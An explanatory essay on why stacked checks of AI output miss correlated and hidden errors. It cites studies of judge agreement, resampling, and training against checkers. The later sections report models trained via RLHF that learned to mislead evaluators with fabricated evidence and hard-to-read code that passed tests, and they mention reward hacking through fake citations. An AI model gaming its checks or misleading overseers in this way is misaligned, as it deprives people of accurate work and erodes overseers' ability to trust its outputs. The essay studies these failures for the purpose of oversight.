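Suppose two checkers each catch 80% of errors, and an overseer rejects whatever either of them flags. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of errors. If they miss exactly the same errors, both miss 20%, and the second checker catches nothing the first missed. A second checker also brings more false alarms. Two independent checkers who each reject 10% of correct derivations would together reject 19%.

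Most pairs fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this. If the miss rates are *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub>, and *ρ* is the correlation between the misses, the share that both miss is

*m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub> + *ρ*√[*m*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *m*<sub>1</sub>)*m*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *m*<sub>2</sub>)].

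For the two checkers above, the chance that both miss an error is 0.04 + 0.16*ρ*. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge the same factual claims and found that their errors had an average correlation of about 0.25. With that correlation, the two checkers would both miss the same 8% of errors, twice as many as if they were independent.

Using models from different developers may do little to stop them from accepting the same false claims. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, both models accepted 8.9% of false claims when they came from different families and 9.8% when they came from the same family, although errors were less correlated across families (0.26) than within them (0.36). With another way of reading the verdicts, the share of false claims that both accepted was slightly higher across families. The models' accuracy mattered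 more than whether they came from the same family. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors, so better checkers may also be less independent.

An overseer can find some shared errors without knowing the answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, for instance that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If two models accept both claims, each must be wrong about one. An overseer could likewise ask models separately whether a linear system has a solution and whether it has none. This check does not expose models that accept the false claim and reject the true one.

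Adding more checkers soon stops helping. In Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The number of independent votes that *k* judges are worth is roughly

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*],

where *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.391, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes, and even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although fewer than one such item would be expected from independent judges. When they all agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. These figures may overstate the problem for mathematics, because "right" here meant agreeing with the majority of 100 people on questions that people often dispute.

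But model judges share blind spots in mathematics too. Iyengar analysed eight model judges' verdicts on 11,015 wrong answers to competition problems, and a third of the answers were accepted by at least six judges. Using the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict slightly raised the share of wrong answers accepted, from 50.7% to 53.4%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change cut that share by a quarter. Whether more verdicts help therefore depends on whether most judges already catch most of the errors.

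Groups of people have the same problem. Epping and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 10% of the cells were cancerous and individual students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. A majority vote of seven students missed even more, because most voters overlooked the typical cancerous cell. Rejecting anything that even one voter flags would avoid this but cause many more false alarms.

### The errors that get through

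A check changes the kinds of errors that remain as well as their number. Herklotz and colleagues, who studied AI feedback on a statistics exam, distinguish errors that students can easily identify from convincingly worded false explanations. A student will probably notice if an answer of €0.30 is marked wrong because the key says 30 cents, but may not notice a false explanation of a concept and may learn something wrong from it.

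Suppose 8% of derivations have a visible error, which a checker catches 90% of the time, and 2% have a hidden error, which the checker catches 10% of the time.

| Per 1,000 derivations | Before the check | After one check | After two checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible errors | 80 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Hidden errors | 20 | 18 | 16.2 |
| Hidden share of errors | 20% | 69% | 95% |

The check removes 74 of the 100 errors, but hidden errors rise from 20% of the original errors to 69% of the 26 that remain. A second check of the same kind catches only 35% of the remaining errors, although the checker is no worse than before. Someone who measured the checker on fresh derivations would therefore overestimate the share of errors it would catch in derivations that had already passed a similar check.

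Detection rates vary with the kind of error. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), AI systems looked for errors that researchers had planted in scientific papers. Most systems caught more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones, and the strongest caught 57 to 73% of the subtle ones.

Stronger models' errors are often harder to detect as well. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's solutions. One checker, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by the small Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so differences in difficulty are unlikely to explain the gap. Stronger models made fewer obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, and reasoned consistently from their early errors, much as in the derivation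 with slip A.

This takes away some of the benefit of a better model. Suppose the weaker model is wrong 30% of the time, the stronger one is wrong 10% of the time, and the checker raises no false alarms. With those detection rates, the chance that a derivation is wrong after passing the check is 12% for the weaker model and 8% for the stronger one. The stronger model makes two-thirds fewer errors, but the risk after a pass is only about one-third lower.

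Programs show a similar pattern. Iyengar reports that 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, passed a fixed set of tests, compared with 31% of those by GPT-4o. For checkers that give a score, the difference between a weaker and a stronger model disappeared when Iyengar adjusted the passing score so that each model's correct answers passed equally often. Developers should therefore re-evaluate a check whenever they change the model.

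Retrying until something passes makes selection stronger. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 1% of its attempts, and a checker catches 90% of wrong attempts and passes all correct ones. Of 1,000 attempts, 10 correct ones and 99 wrong ones pass, so about 91% of those that pass are wrong. Extra attempts make it more likely that something passes, but as *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) explains, they cannot separate wrong answers that pass from right ones. A proof checker such as Lean avoids this problem because it doesn't accept invalid proofs.

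### Training a model to pass the check

Training can strengthen the selection because it changes what the model writes next. Suppose each round of training makes a kind of derivation more common in proportion to how often it passes. In the pile with 8% visible and 2% hidden errors, let the checker wrongly reject 21.1% of correct derivations. Derivations with hidden errors pass 90% of the time and correct ones 78.9%, so hidden errors become more common relative to correct work in every round. After 20 rounds, visible errors have almost vanished, but 24% of the derivations contain a hidden error. Real training is more complicated, but any error that passes more often than correct work has an advantage. Models that learned to exploit automatic scorers produced errors of this kind.

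Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that this can happen with human checkers. They trained small models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people are likely to approve. The models answered questions about long passages or wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program, and earned more for correct verdicts.

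| Task | Source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | People's judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | General preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models were barely more accurate, but evaluators approved their outputs more often. The table covers only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which tasks it failed cannot explain the higher approval rate. The evaluators did not make less effort either. They used the full three minutes for answers and spent slightly longer on programs by the trained model.

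The trained question-answering model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and fabricated more convincing evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on a few simple tests of their own. Its wrong programs often passed all of these tests, even though the model had never been given them, while the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first one.

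Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their outputs were correct. These models' wrong outputs misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem. For linear systems, a developer can reward answers that pass substitution, so a wrong solution earns no reward, however persuasive it is. Substitution still does not test the steps.

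The models in this experiment are now very old, neither task was mathematical, and the programming reward only imitated human judgment. Later work supports parts of the result. Zhou and colleagues found that stronger models' errors are harder to detect, although their experiment did not isolate the effect of training. In Zhu and colleagues' verifiability tests, raters caught fewer of one model's wrong answers after the model had preference training, but that evidence was weak. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) extends the idea to references. Someone has to check the references to tell well-sourced answers from those that only look well sourced, and preference training leaves out that laborious step.

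A check of ordinary classroom work can fail for many reasons, but nobody has optimised the work to pass it. A student who loses a minus sign does not try thousands of versions to find one in which the marker overlooks it. A teacher who plants an error in a worked example usually wants students to find it, or marks it for them. AI tutors are a partial exception. Their developers do not train them against a particular student's check, but may have trained them on the approval of other people, and the same clear layout and confident tone can mislead those people too.
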